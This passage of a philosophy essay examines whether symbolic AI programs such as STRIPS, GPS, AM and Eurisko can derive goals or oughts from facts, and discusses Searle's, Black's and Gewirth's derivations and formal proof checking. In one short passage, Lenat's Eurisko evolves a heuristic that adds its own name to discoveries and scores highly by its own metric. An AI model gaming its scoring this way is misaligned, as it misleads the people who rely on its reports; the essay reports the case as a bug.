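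With the "want" premise restored and the "do" rule deleted, the program can still find out that the traveller is at his desk, because the instruction to check his location is a separate rule. It can also work out the route. But it stops there, because nothing connects the route and the "want" premise to a command.

We can also remove the routine that obeys commands while keeping all sixteen premises. The program still deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)), but nothing happens, which fits the earlier analogy with Hume's claim about motivation.

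Read literally, the "want" premise states a fact about what somebody wants. The "do" rule turns such facts into commands, so it is a crude bridge principle. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the rule when McCarthy presented the paper. He objected, in *Discussion of the Paper*, that "Walk from your desk to your car!" could not follow from the premises "in any serious sense", because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might decide to cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless but could not guarantee the premises.

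McCarthy was right that the command follows once the program has the rule. But the rule is flawed because it produces a command for every plan that would work, as Bar-Hillel's taxi example shows. If McCarthy had added premises about taxis, the program would have deduced that it should both walk to the car and phone for a taxi. It is plausible that people ought to take the *necessary* means to their ends, but much less plausible that they ought to take every *sufficient* one.

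McCarthy wrote that the "want" premise "sets the goal". He expected a machine that could find its way around as well as a person to have nearly all the premises in memory already, except for this one and the traveller's location, which a routine would supply. He never suggested that the program might deduce the "want" premise from the others. It is the first axiom listed in *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), an updated version of the example.

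### Differences, plans and intentions

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw developed from the late 1950s, works without a "want" statement. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the user specifies a start state, a goal state and a set of operators, which change one state into another. The program looks for a difference between the current state and the goal state, then uses a table to find operators that might reduce that kind of difference. This method is called means-ends analysis.

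Newell and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce. His car won't start without a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries. His goal is now to get to a repair shop, although the original problem mentioned neither shops nor batteries.

In this sense, symbolic programs have derived goals from facts almost from the beginning. But each of these subgoals depends on an earlier goal as well as on facts. If the user leaves out the goal state, GPS has nothing to compare the current state with, so it finds no difference and selects no operator.

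A planner called STRIPS made the place of the goal even more explicit. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given description of the world to one in which "a given goal formula" is provable. The encyclopedia article *Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver* has a small example about a monkey:

```
Initial state:  At(A), Level(low), BoxAt(C), BananasAt(B)
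Goal state:     Have(bananas)
```

The monkey is on the floor at A, the box is at C, and the bananas are hanging out of reach at B. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb it and take the bananas. Each action has preconditions and effects. To take the bananas, for example, the monkey must be at B and on the box, and the effect is Have(bananas). The planner finds that the monkey should walk to C, push the box to B, climb up and take the bananas.

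If we change only the goal, to BoxAt(A), the planner returns a plan for the monkey to fetch the box instead. Nothing in the initial state or the available actions makes one plan better than the other. If we delete the goal, a planner that treats a missing goal as an empty list of conditions will return a plan with no steps, because the initial state already meets every condition on the list.

This example supports part of Froese's argument but also creates a problem for it. No line of the monkey problem contains "want", "do" or "ought". Have(bananas) is a descriptive sentence, and it could also appear in the initial state, where it would mean that the monkey already has the bananas. It is a goal only because of its place in the input and what the planner does with it. So a program can have purely factual representations, as Froese assumes, and still have a goal in the plain sense, which it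 receives without deriving it from anything. Froese's defenders have to rely on the requirement that the goal be the system's own.

Belief-desire-intention agents, which computer scientists began to develop in the 1980s, are modelled more closely on the way people decide what to do. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that an intention involves a commitment that even a strong desire lacks. Someone who intends to take the morning train has settled the matter and stops considering plans that would make her miss it. A belief-desire-intention agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, works out which of its desires it could now pursue, commits to some of them as intentions, and carries out the next step of a plan.

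Suppose a household robot desires to keep the fern alive and the house quiet. When it detects that its owner is asleep, it may water the fern with a can instead of a noisy pump. If its programmers had given it no desires and no rules for generating them, believing that its owner was asleep would give it no reason to choose either.

One well-known logic for such agents does allow goals to follow from beliefs. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque count something as an agent's goal if it is true in every world the agent has chosen to aim at, and they require the agent to choose only from worlds it believes possible. If a robot is certain that its battery will run flat, the battery runs flat in every world the robot believes possible, and therefore in every world it has chosen. A flat battery then counts as one of the robot's goals. This is much like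 the principle that whatever must be the case ought to be. The only goals derived this way are things the robot already expects to happen, so they never give it a reason to change anything.

### Pearl's conditional oughts

A planner like STRIPS treats a goal as something that a plan either reaches or fails to reach. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the goal with a ranking of outcomes, and showed how a program could use it to compute statements containing "ought". His 1993 paper *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* sets aside oughts that come from moral convictions or other people's expectations. It deals with the kind that serve a person's own interests, such as avoiding danger. On Pearl's account, "you ought to do A if C" means roughly that if you learn that C is true, the expected utility of doing A is much higher than that of not doing it. (Expected utility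 is the desirability of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.)

The program needs three inputs: a ranking of possible worlds by how surprising they would be, a ranking of those worlds by how desirable they are, and a causal network, which is a diagram of what directly influences what.

Pearl's first example is "if it is cloudy, you ought to take an umbrella". Worlds with rain but no clouds get a surprise score of 1. All the others get 0, meaning they are serious possibilities. Worlds where it rains and you have no umbrella get a desirability of −1, and all the others get 0. If it is cloudy, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a serious possibility, so leaving the matter to chance scores −1. Taking an umbrella rules that outcome out and scores 0, which is higher, so you ought to take it.

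We can repeat the deletion test by setting the desirability of every world to 0. Both options then score 0, and the program derives no ought. If we instead assign −1 to the worlds where it rains and you *do* have an umbrella, as someone who wants to get wet might, the same beliefs about the weather imply that you ought to leave the umbrella behind.

Facts still strongly affect what a program concludes an agent ought to do. In another of Pearl's examples, a robot reports that it is too dark, and a second robot concludes that the first ought to push the light switch up. When the second robot learns that the switch is already up, it infers that the switch must be abnormal and concludes that the first robot ought to push it down. The conclusion reverses even though the first robot prefers light to darkness throughout. Facts can also correct a silly conclusion. In its simplest form, Pearl's method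 implies that if it is cloudy and you have no umbrella, you ought to stop the rain. Pearl would fix this by adding the information that people can't control the weather.

Pearl writes that "one can perhaps get by without explicit reference to desire", but this means at most that desires may go unstated, perhaps because everyone in the conversation shares them, as with a preference for staying dry. He is criticising logicians who studied "ought" in isolation, and his point is that knowledge of probabilities and causes is absolutely necessary. A page later he says that, in practice, all three inputs, including the desirability ranking, would have to be fully specified.

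Whether Pearl's program derives an ought from an is depends on how we read the desirability ranking. If the ranking records what some agent in fact prefers, then all three inputs are factual, and the ought follows from them by Pearl's definition of the word. A symbolic program can carry out this derivation. But the resulting ought is only instrumental. It is a factual claim about what serves the agent's preferences, and it doesn't show that those preferences are good.

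### What Simon and Newell accepted

The founders of symbolic AI acknowledged that their programs did not produce their own ultimate goals. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would infer that some strategy "will achieve its assigned goal". Simon also applied this limit to people, stating that reason is "wholly instrumental" (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). It can help us reach a destination, but it cannot tell us which one to choose.

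*Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes a fuller statement from the same 1983 book by Simon. Choosing a course of action by reason, Simon writes, first requires "a set of should's, or values to be achieved" and a set of facts about the world. He says that anyone who tries to justify these inputs by logic will only arrive at further inputs that are postulated in the same way. He applies this to the facts as well as the values. Logic alone could not have supplied the monkey's planner with either the location of the bananas or the goal of getting them.

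Simon held a view of this kind long before he worked on computers. According to Spender, he wrote an undergraduate paper in the 1930s on how the city government of Milwaukee divided scarce funds between competing aims. While writing it, he realised that people's choice of values determined how they interpreted the facts. He also called himself a logical positivist, and the logical positivists denied that statements about values had any scientific meaning.

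Simon suggested an exercise for anyone who doubted that reasoning can do little by itself, which was to read Hitler's *Mein Kampf* as though preparing to debate it. *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (IWP Books, 2022) reproduces his suggestion. He expected most readers to dispute many of the book's supposed facts, and he chose it because agreement was unlikely to make them less critical. A program could help correct the disputed facts, but if it had no values to start from, it would still have no grounds for rejecting the book's aims.

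Newell made the same assumption part of his theory of what an intelligent agent is. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), he proposed that we can often predict what a system will do from its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it, without knowing how it works internally. This relies on what he calls the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell presents this as a law describing how agents behave, like a law of physics, rather than a rule about what they *ought* to do.

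Newell defines a goal as a piece of knowledge about a state of affairs. It has the same form as any other knowledge but is "structurally distinguished" so that it can play a different part in the agent's behaviour. This definition fits STRIPS exactly. Newell's theory assumes that an agent has goals and does not explain how it acquires its first one.

Newell found that even when an agent has goals, its knowledge often doesn't determine what it will do. If two actions would reach the same goal, the principle selects both. If the agent has two goals, he adds a principle that favours actions that achieve both, but sometimes no action does. The theory then needs preferences between the goals, and these cannot always come from knowing which goal better serves a higher one. Newell concludes that "there need not exist any state of knowledge that would determine the action."

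Newell's point sounds much like Froese's claim that no number of facts can force a choice. If anything it is stronger, since Newell's agent already has goals. But Newell was not describing a breakdown, because a computer running a program always does something definite. The program's lower-level workings determine its next step even when its knowledge and goals do not.

Newell also comments on systems that avoid the problem by ranking every possible outcome in advance. He says they work only because somebody has supplied a complete set of preferences, and he thinks this "abandons the enterprise" of explaining action by knowledge and goals. The same complaint would apply to the desirability ranking Pearl published thirteen years later.

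Froese and the founders largely agree about what a symbolic program can deduce, but not about whether the limit matters. Froese thinks a system that must get its ultimate ends from elsewhere lacks something essential to having a mind. Simon thought human reason must also get its ends from elsewhere. If he was right, the limit is no reason to rank symbolic AI below human reasoning, though Froese could still reply that a person has more than reasoning to draw on.

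### Programs that form new goals

In 1991, however, Simon remarked that our goals are often vague and "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it". Pamela McCorduck quotes him in *Herbert Simon*, a chapter of her memoir about the pioneers of AI. For example, a person exploring a city without a plan may come across a pottery studio and end up wanting to be a potter. If a symbolic program could do something similar, its goals would not all have to come from a user.

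The best-known early candidate is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis at Stanford in 1976. AM had no theorem to prove or problem to solve. It started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. Each task had a numerical priority based on the reasons for doing it. AM carried out the task with the highest priority, and the results led to new concepts and tasks.

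One of AM's heuristics was to examine the inputs that give an operation its most extreme results. AM had come across the operation of listing a number's divisors, so it looked for numbers with very few. It created the concept of numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes, rated it highly and investigated it further. It eventually conjectured that every whole number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

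AM generated the goal of investigating primes, although nobody had given it that goal or put primes among its initial concepts. This makes AM a stronger counterexample than GPS, because the goal was not simply a means to a result that Lenat had specified, as the trip to the repair shop was a means of getting to nursery school. But Lenat did supply the standard of interest, through heuristics that determined which features made a concept worth pursuing and how much each reason counted. With the opposite ratings, AM would have dropped primes and worked on concepts that its actual ratings made uninteresting.

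In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM's success also depended on its programming language, Lisp. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that small changes to those programs often produced other meaningful concepts. This affects how much credit AM deserves for its discoveries, but some of its goals were still new.

The next step is to let a program revise its standards as well. Lenat's later program Eurisko could create and modify its own heuristics, and it scored each one by how valuable it had been. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture.

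Lenat regarded this as a bug, and by his standards it was one. The heuristic nevertheless scored very well under Eurisko's own scoring system. Eurisko could replace a heuristic that scored badly, but it would have needed a further standard to judge whether the scores themselves were right.

Other agents change their goals when events do not go as expected. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha described one called ARTUE in 2010, in work on what they call goal-driven autonomy. While such an agent carries out a plan, it compares what happens with what the plan predicted. If the two differ, it looks for an explanation and uses it to decide whether to adopt a new goal. For example, a robot delivering parcels might find that a corridor is unexpectedly hot, infer that there is a fire, put the parcels down and adopt the goal of raising the alarm.

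The new goal need not serve the old one. Raising the alarm doesn't help the robot deliver its parcels, and nobody gave it that goal at the start of its round. But the robot could go from "there is a fire" to "raise the alarm" only because its engineers had provided a rule linking a kind of explanation to a kind of goal.

Replacing these specific rules with a general one, such as "remove the cause of whatever went differently from the plan", would cover situations nobody foresaw, but it would also treat every surprise as a problem. If a lift arrived sooner than the robot predicted, the robot would try to slow it down. To avoid this, the agent has to distinguish bad surprises from good ones, and it can't do that from a failed prediction alone.

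So programs can acquire goals that nobody foresaw, including final goals, which they pursue for their own sake. In each case, though, an engineer supplied something, such as a rating, a scoring system or a rule about fires, that made certain facts count in favour of certain goals. People are in a similar position, since nobody chooses to find patterns interesting or fires alarming before having any preferences.

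### Is a goal-making rule a fact, a cause or a norm?

Suppose an engineer gives a robot the rule "if the battery is low, adopt the goal of recharging". This seems to be a simple counterexample to Froese, because the rule takes a fact about the battery and produces a goal, but the same wording can have several different functions.

A rule about goals can describe what a robot does. For example, a manual might state that the robot adopts the goal of recharging when its battery is low. This is a factual claim, and it is false if the robot ignores its battery and runs flat.

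In the control program, the rule is an instruction. When the battery reading is low, the program stores "recharge" as a goal without needing to infer anything. McCarthy drew a similar distinction for the Advice Taker, between heuristics that serve as premises in deductions and those that the program would only obey.

The rule can also be a norm, in which case a robot that ignores a low battery has violated it, even if a broken wire explains why.

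A description and a norm may have identical wording, but we can tell them apart by what people correct when the robot's behavior doesn't match the rule. If the robot runs out of power and the engineer rewrites the manual, she is treating the rule as a description, whereas if she repairs the robot, she is treating it as a norm.

The rule produces a goal from a fact when it acts as a cause, just as the fern robot's watering instruction did. When it serves as a premise in a deduction, it is another bridge principle. The dispute with Froese is about the rule as a norm, particularly whether it could be a norm for the robot as well as for the engineer.

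One way to make the rule the robot's own would be to have the robot correct itself. A second program could check whether the robot adopts the goal of recharging when it should, and repair the control program if it doesn't. The rule would then be a standard for the robot, at least in the sense that the robot changes itself to fit it. Froese could object that the checking program is just another cause, and that it works properly only by the engineer's standards. An opponent could answer that the parts of a brain that detect mistakes are also just causes, except that no engineer built them. The two sides would then disagree about whether a norm's origin can stop it from belonging to the system that follows it, and inspecting the code will not resolve that.

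The robot might not need the recharging rule. Almost every task takes power, so a robot that can do means-ends analysis will derive the goal of recharging from nearly any other goal. After its last task, it has no reason to recharge, whereas a robot with the standing rule will keep returning to its charger. The robot with the rule would follow a rule to drain its battery just as reliably, so its recharging doesn't show that it cares about staying alive.

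## Attempts to derive an ought by formal reasoning

In all these programs, an engineer supplied the link between facts and goals. Some philosophers have argued that the link is already present in the meaning of a word like "promise", or in what it takes to act or to have a reason. If they are right, a program could derive an ought from facts and definitions. The theorems about entailment do not rule this out.

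### Searle's promise

John Searle published the best-known attempt sixteen years before he devised the Chinese room. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from a remark by a man called Jones and ends with an obligation. Here are his five statements in a program's notation, with "pay" short for paying Smith five dollars:

```
1. Said(jones, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars")
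2. Promised(jones, pay)
3. UndertookObligation(jones, pay)
4. HasObligation(jones, pay)
5. Ought(jones, pay)
```

The program needs a rule for each step. The rule from 1 to 2 is the fact about English that, under certain conditions, anyone who says these words makes a promise. For example, both men must be conscious and speak English, and Jones must not be joking, acting in a play or under hypnosis. Searle regards these conditions as empirical, so the program can store a further fact that they hold. He thinks the rule from 2 to 3 is true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. He also regards the last two rules as tautologies, though they hold only "other things being equal", since Smith might release Jones from his promise. Jones ought to pay whether or not paying would get him anything he wants, so the resulting ought is not instrumental.

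The phrase "other things being equal" might hide a value judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a reason against paying. Searle replies that the condition holds as long as nobody can actually give such a reason, and in that case nobody has to evaluate anything. A program could treat this as a default, concluding that Jones ought to keep his promise unless it can derive a reason against it. But it can't recognise such a reason without rules about what counts as one. If Jones had promised to beat up a neighbour, a program without these rules would conclude that he ought to do it. Searle's fallback is to move the phrase into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". This claim is weaker but still contains an ought.

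Critics disagree about where a norm enters the derivation. Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise entails at least a provisional obligation, but denies that facts alone can establish that someone has promised. Thomson and Thomson (1969), in *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, object to the last two steps. R. M. Hare, who held that moral judgements prescribe actions, objected to the rule that a promise creates an obligation. He compared promising to baseball. A spectator can report that the rules require a player who is out to leave the field, but a player who concludes "so I ought to leave" has accepted those rules. Hare argued that the rule about promises likewise works as a premise only for people who already accept that they ought to keep promises.

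J. L. Mackie developed a similar objection in *Ethics* (1977). Someone who describes the institution of promising from outside treats its rules as facts about what it requires, and can conclude only that it requires Jones to pay. Someone who speaks from within the institution uses the rules instead of describing them, and can conclude that Jones ought to pay. But that speaker has endorsed the rules, and the endorsement does not follow logically from the facts about the institution.

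Searle had anticipated this kind of objection. He agreed that people can ask whether to have an institution of promising, but he thought that, within the institution, asking whether one ought to keep one's promises was as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. He also imagined an anthropologist who goes through the five steps and means only that, according to the people she is studying, Jones ought to pay. Searle replied that her argument does not make the original one invalid.

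He is right about that, but the same form of argument works for institutions that most people reject. Suppose a society has a duelling code. Under the right conditions, anyone who says "I demand satisfaction" issues a challenge, and a challenge by definition obliges the other person to fight. If Jones says these words to Smith, a program with these rules will conclude that Smith ought to fight him. A critic of duelling can understand the word "challenge" and still deny this conclusion. A defender of Searle might answer that in Searle's example Jones took on his debt voluntarily, whereas the duelling code imposes a duty on Smith. But then the derivation relies on the claim that voluntary undertakings are binding, which looks more like a moral principle than a fact about English.

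In *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation*, Tsohatzidis (2020) objects instead that promises don't always create obligations. Suppose Tom wrongly believes that a friend has lost a wallet and promises to find it. His promise is real, but he can't be obliged to find a lost wallet that doesn't exist. The qualification "other things being equal" doesn't answer the objection, because Tom never had an obligation that something else could cancel or outweigh. Searle's definition needs repair, but adding the factual condition that the lost wallet exists might be enough, so the objection does less to defend Hume's law than Mackie's does.

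Tsohatzidis also argues that Searle's later work undermines the claim that his premises are purely factual. In the 1990s Searle came to hold that all institutions involve rights and obligations, and that languages are institutions. On that view, even the statement that Jones uttered a sentence of English is partly normative.

Even if the derivation succeeds, the ought applies to Jones, not to the program that runs it. A household robot could print "I hereby promise to water the fern", but by Searle's own conditions it would not have made a promise unless it was conscious, so printing the words would not by itself give it an obligation.

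### Black's chess argument

The philosopher Max Black published a shorter argument in the same year, about the chess players Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik, whose name he spelled "Botwinnik":

```
Fischer wants to mate Botwinnik.
Moving the queen is the only way to do it.
Therefore, Fischer should move the queen.
```

Moving the queen is a necessary means to mate, which makes this more plausible than McCarthy's rule for getting to the airport.

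Black thought the conclusion, that Fischer should move the queen, was something like advice to Fischer and not merely another fact. The premises do not force anyone to advise him, but Black thought that anyone who accepted them and went on to say whether Fischer should move the queen would have to say that he should.

One way to test this is to add a premise, since adding premises never makes a deductively valid argument invalid. Suppose a gangster has threatened to hurt Fischer's family if he wins, and Fischer wants to protect them more than he wants to win. Black's two premises are still true, but the conclusion that Fischer should move the queen, all things considered, now seems false. Pearl's method avoids this problem because its ranking of outcomes can reflect both wants, whereas Black's premises include only one.

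Black could reply that Fischer should move the queen *as far as mating Botwinnik is concerned*. This conclusion follows, but it adds very little to the premise that moving the queen is the only way to mate him.

To get more than this, the argument needs a bridge principle about means and ends. Two principles are easy to confuse here:

```
Narrow: If you want an end, you ought to take the only means to it.
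Wide:   You ought to see to it that, if you want an end,
        you take the only means to it.
```

Suppose a burglar wants to open a safe and can do so only by threatening the caretaker. According to the narrow principle, he ought to threaten her. The wide principle is much more plausible because it lets him comply by giving up his plan. But Black's argument needs the narrow principle, because the wide one also lets Fischer comply by no longer wanting to win.

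The norm therefore comes from the unstated principle about means, and the result is at most an instrumental ought. A chess program, like the monkey's planner, can work without even an instrumental ought.

### Gewirth's principle of generic rights

Fischer could escape Black's conclusion by not wanting to win. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to close off this kind of escape by starting from what an agent needs whatever it wants. His argument, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), runs roughly as follows:

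1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, meaning that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every other agent can reason in the same way, so every agent has these rights.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. The rights are "generic" because they protect what all action requires. He thought an agent who denied the principle would contradict itself.

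*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) encodes the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. Users write premises and proof steps in a formal language, and the program checks whether each step follows. Automatic provers can fill in small steps, and the tool Nitpick searches for countermodels, interpretations that make the premises true and the conclusion false. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second.

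Gewirth reasons from the agent's own point of view, so the formalisation of his argument uses a kind of validity that the philosopher David Kaplan developed for words like "I" and "now". "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. Most of the axioms are supposed to hold in this way, whoever the speaker is.

Besides definitions and the rules of the background logic, the 2019 version has nine axioms, two of which share a row in this table:

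| Axiom, in words | Is it factual? |
|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent. | It is a metaphysical claim without an "ought". |
| If an agent acts on a purpose, that purpose is good for the agent. | Yes, if "good" means only that the agent values it. |
| If a purpose is good for an agent, so is whatever the agent needs for it. | Yes, on the same reading, though people often fail to value what they need. |
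| Agents need freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Yes, though one could dispute it. |
| An agent can have freedom and well-being, and can also lack them. | Yes. |
| If something is possible and necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case. | No. This is a norm. |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. | No. It links one ought to another. |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state is not possible. | Yes, but it is false on an ordinary reading. |

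Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's stated premises were not enough. They had to spell out how goodness leads to obligation and what interference is, and replace "ought implies can" with the stronger principle that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible. They describe the issues they fixed in Gewirth's argument as "(minor)", but the axiom about goodness and obligation is the most important part of the proof for anyone interested in Hume's law.

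If we delete the goodness axiom, we can interpret the remaining eight so that nothing is obligatory, as in the case of the drowning child. Seven of them don't mention obligation, so they can stay true. The eighth, the principle that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible, is also true because nothing ought to be the case. But the conclusion is false, since no agent has a right if nobody has an obligation. The first ought therefore has to come from the goodness axiom, at the step from "my freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me" to "I ought to have freedom and well-being".

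Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation in this axiom as instrumental, yet by the end of the proof it has become an obligation on everyone else. An ought that comes from one person's purposes doesn't automatically create obligations for others. In the chess game, suppose that Fischer ought to mate Botwinnik in the sense that mating him serves Fischer's purposes. If this were the sort of ought that appears in the proof, it would follow that mating Botwinnik ought to be possible, and then that Botwinnik ought not to interfere. But Botwinnik does nothing wrong by defending his king.

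A defender of Gewirth can answer that winning at chess is optional, while no agent can do without freedom and well-being. That explains why every agent would demand them from others, but it doesn't show that others have to accept the demand. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar objection in *After Virtue* (1981), arguing that needing something is very different from having a right to it.

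One half of the interference axiom is reasonable: if somebody successfully interferes with my well-being, I can't have it. The other half implies that whenever I can't have well-being, somebody is interfering, which is false if a landslide has buried my house. Counting the landslide as "somebody" would avoid this, but then my right to well-being would partly be a right against interference by landslides. The proof relies on this second half when it uses the axiom to replace "possible" with "nobody interferes".

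Nitpick found a model in which all the axioms are true, so the axioms are consistent. But the model contains only one individual, so it doesn't show that the axioms would be plausible in a world where agents can interfere with each other.

Some researchers have hoped that Gewirth's principle could make advanced AI safe. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller cite a 2014 proposal by András Kornai, who argued that a machine following the principle would be logically committed to respecting the rights of all agents, including humans. *Safety without alignment* (2023) suggests that ethical behaviour may require a deductive principle like Gewirth's to override an agent's "passions", which in an AI system would correspond to the quantity it maximises.

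Gewirth's argument reverses Hume's view that reason serves the passions, so it needs both a proof and a mechanism by which reasoning motivates action. A robot that contradicts itself faces no penalty unless an engineer builds one in. The proof also assumes an agent that has chosen its own purposes, so it can't establish that a symbolic program is such an agent, which Froese would deny.

### Consistency tests for machines

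A less ambitious approach is to use reasoning to reject goals and plans instead of producing them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson had already rejected the idea that machines ought to reflect whatever people happen to prefer. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), they propose that machines test their plans for consistency, an idea that goes back to Immanuel Kant. They start from what it takes to have a reason, arguing that if I think certain reasons justify my action, then to be consistent I must think they justify the same action for anyone else to whom they apply.

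One of their examples is a theft from a shop. A program could represent it like this:

```
Plan: If I want an item on display and can get away with stealing it,
      I will steal it.
Test: Can I rationally believe that everyone follows this plan,
      while I still want the item, can get away with stealing it,
      and steal it?
```

If everyone followed the thief's plan, shops would install better security and the thief would no longer get away with it. The plan therefore fails the test set by the ethical principle and is unethical. Whether a plan passes this test depends on facts that can be observed, for example by surveying shop owners about how they would react to widespread theft. The same test rules out using an ambulance's siren on every trip if drivers would start to ignore sirens they heard all the time.

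Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based, and hence symbolic. They accept that an ought can't be derived from facts, and argue that this favours symbolic AI because explicit principles can supply the oughts that observations of human behaviour cannot. Froese draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same gap between facts and oughts.

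Their proposal doesn't refute Hume's law, and they don't claim that it does. The norm enters with the rule that a plan is ethical only if it passes the test. This rule also goes well beyond their remark about reasons. A thief could consistently say that anyone in his position would be justified in stealing, and that he is lucky most people don't try. He has applied his reasons to everyone, but the test also requires that his plan would still work if everyone *acted* on those reasons. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to convince readers of the premise that ethical principles follow from the structure of action.

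The test can also reject harmless plans. Suppose a delivery robot charges at 3 a.m. because the charging station is empty then. If every robot did this, the station would be full, so the plan fails the test. The engineers could avoid this by describing the plan as charging whenever the station is likely to be quiet. But rewording can also let bad plans pass. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of someone who plans to lie for money when his name is John Doe. So few people have that name that the plan would still work if everyone followed it.

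Kim and colleagues add two more tests. One requires the agent to choose whichever acceptable plan it can rationally believe will produce the most total benefit. The other forbids plans that are incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent. They apply the second test to a driver who can brake for a pedestrian but may then be hit from behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, while braking *might* leave the driver behind unharmed, so the first driver should brake.

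A set of prohibitions can produce a positive duty by ruling out every option but one. But in this case, braking passes the test because a safe outcome is possible, "even if this is improbable", as Kim and colleagues put it. A plan that would almost certainly kill the following driver could therefore also pass.

Singh used Isabelle to check a related version of Kant's principle, under which a plan is wrong if everyone following it would defeat its goal. Nitpick found a countermodel showing that the principle does not follow from ordinary deontic logic, so Singh added it as an axiom. From this and a few further assumptions, Isabelle proved that lying is prohibited but joking is permissible. A lie works only if someone believes it, and nobody would believe a statement that everyone used as a lie. Joking is permissible because a joke does not depend on belief.

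Singh also used the proof assistant to discover that the principle is inconsistent if it applies to badly formed plans, such as "eat breakfast, when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast". The philosophical literature had not discussed the need to exclude such plans.

Olson's newer version, in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), has proofs written out by hand. Olson argues that the system needs no built-in moral intuitions about particular actions, only non-moral background facts. In one example, Karli plans to get travel money by making a false promise to repay it. If everyone who wanted travel money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the plan would no longer work. The plan is therefore impermissible in the system. But Kant's principle is the system's moral axiom, and Olson adds the default that any plan not provably permissible is impermissible. This reverses the database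 default under which a robot has no obligation unless it can derive one.

One of the background facts is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever makes a false one. If this were literally true, a single false promise would destroy all trust, and Karli's plan would fail even if nobody else copied it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that "all" and "some" are too crude to express this.

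Another problem arises with a plan never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson proves that this plan is impermissible, because everyone needs help to stay alive, and then concludes that Karli must help someone. But the formula keeps the original purpose, so it actually states that Karli must help someone *in order to have leisure time*. A proof assistant could confirm that the formula follows from the definitions without detecting its odd meaning.

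### What a proof checker can settle

Recent work on other philosophical arguments shows what formal checking can do. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) concerns Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. It checks the theorems in the proof assistants Isabelle and Lean, with help from the AI system Claude, and tracks which postulates each proof uses. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses checked countermodels to show that certain conclusions do not follow from axioms taken from Spinoza's *Ethics*.

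The same methods can show whether an argument for an ought is valid, whether its premises are consistent and whether it needs an unstated premise. This is valuable because unstated premises are easy to miss in prose. But an engineer can always make the argument valid by adding a bridge principle like the one about watering the fern. Isabelle would accept the result immediately, though anyone who doubted the original inference could still doubt the added premise.

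*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a dispute of this kind between AI agents. One agent defended its conclusion with the explicit premise that practices are justified if they fit an essential structure of lived experience. The adjudicator accepted that such a premise could make the argument valid, but ruled against the agent because it had given no reason to believe the premise. Adjudicators upheld nearly all the objections based on the is-ought gap. These rulings are evidence about how AI agents judge arguments, and don't show that such a premise is impossible to justify.

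A valid proof shows that nobody can consistently accept its premises and deny its conclusion, but someone who dislikes the conclusion can still reject a premise. A person who accepts all of Gewirth's axioms except the one that turns goodness into obligation makes no logical mistake, so a better theorem prover would not find one. That person may still be missing something about how they ought to live, but this depends on whether the axiom is true and gives them a reason to act, and checking the proof cannot establish either.

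## The frame problem and the choice of what is relevant

Froese counts the frame problem among the symptoms of the is-ought gap, but in its original form the problem is only about inferring facts from other facts.

McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem in 1969 while trying to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up his number and dialling it. The proof failed because their premises allowed that a person might lose his telephone by looking up a number. They had to add a premise that he still has it afterwards.

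### The technical problem

A murder mystery in Thielscher (1999), *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, shows the same difficulty. A nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it. Suppose a program has two rules about this:

```
If x is poisoned, y is poisoned after someone mixes x into y.
If p is alive and x is poisoned, p is not alive after drinking x.
```

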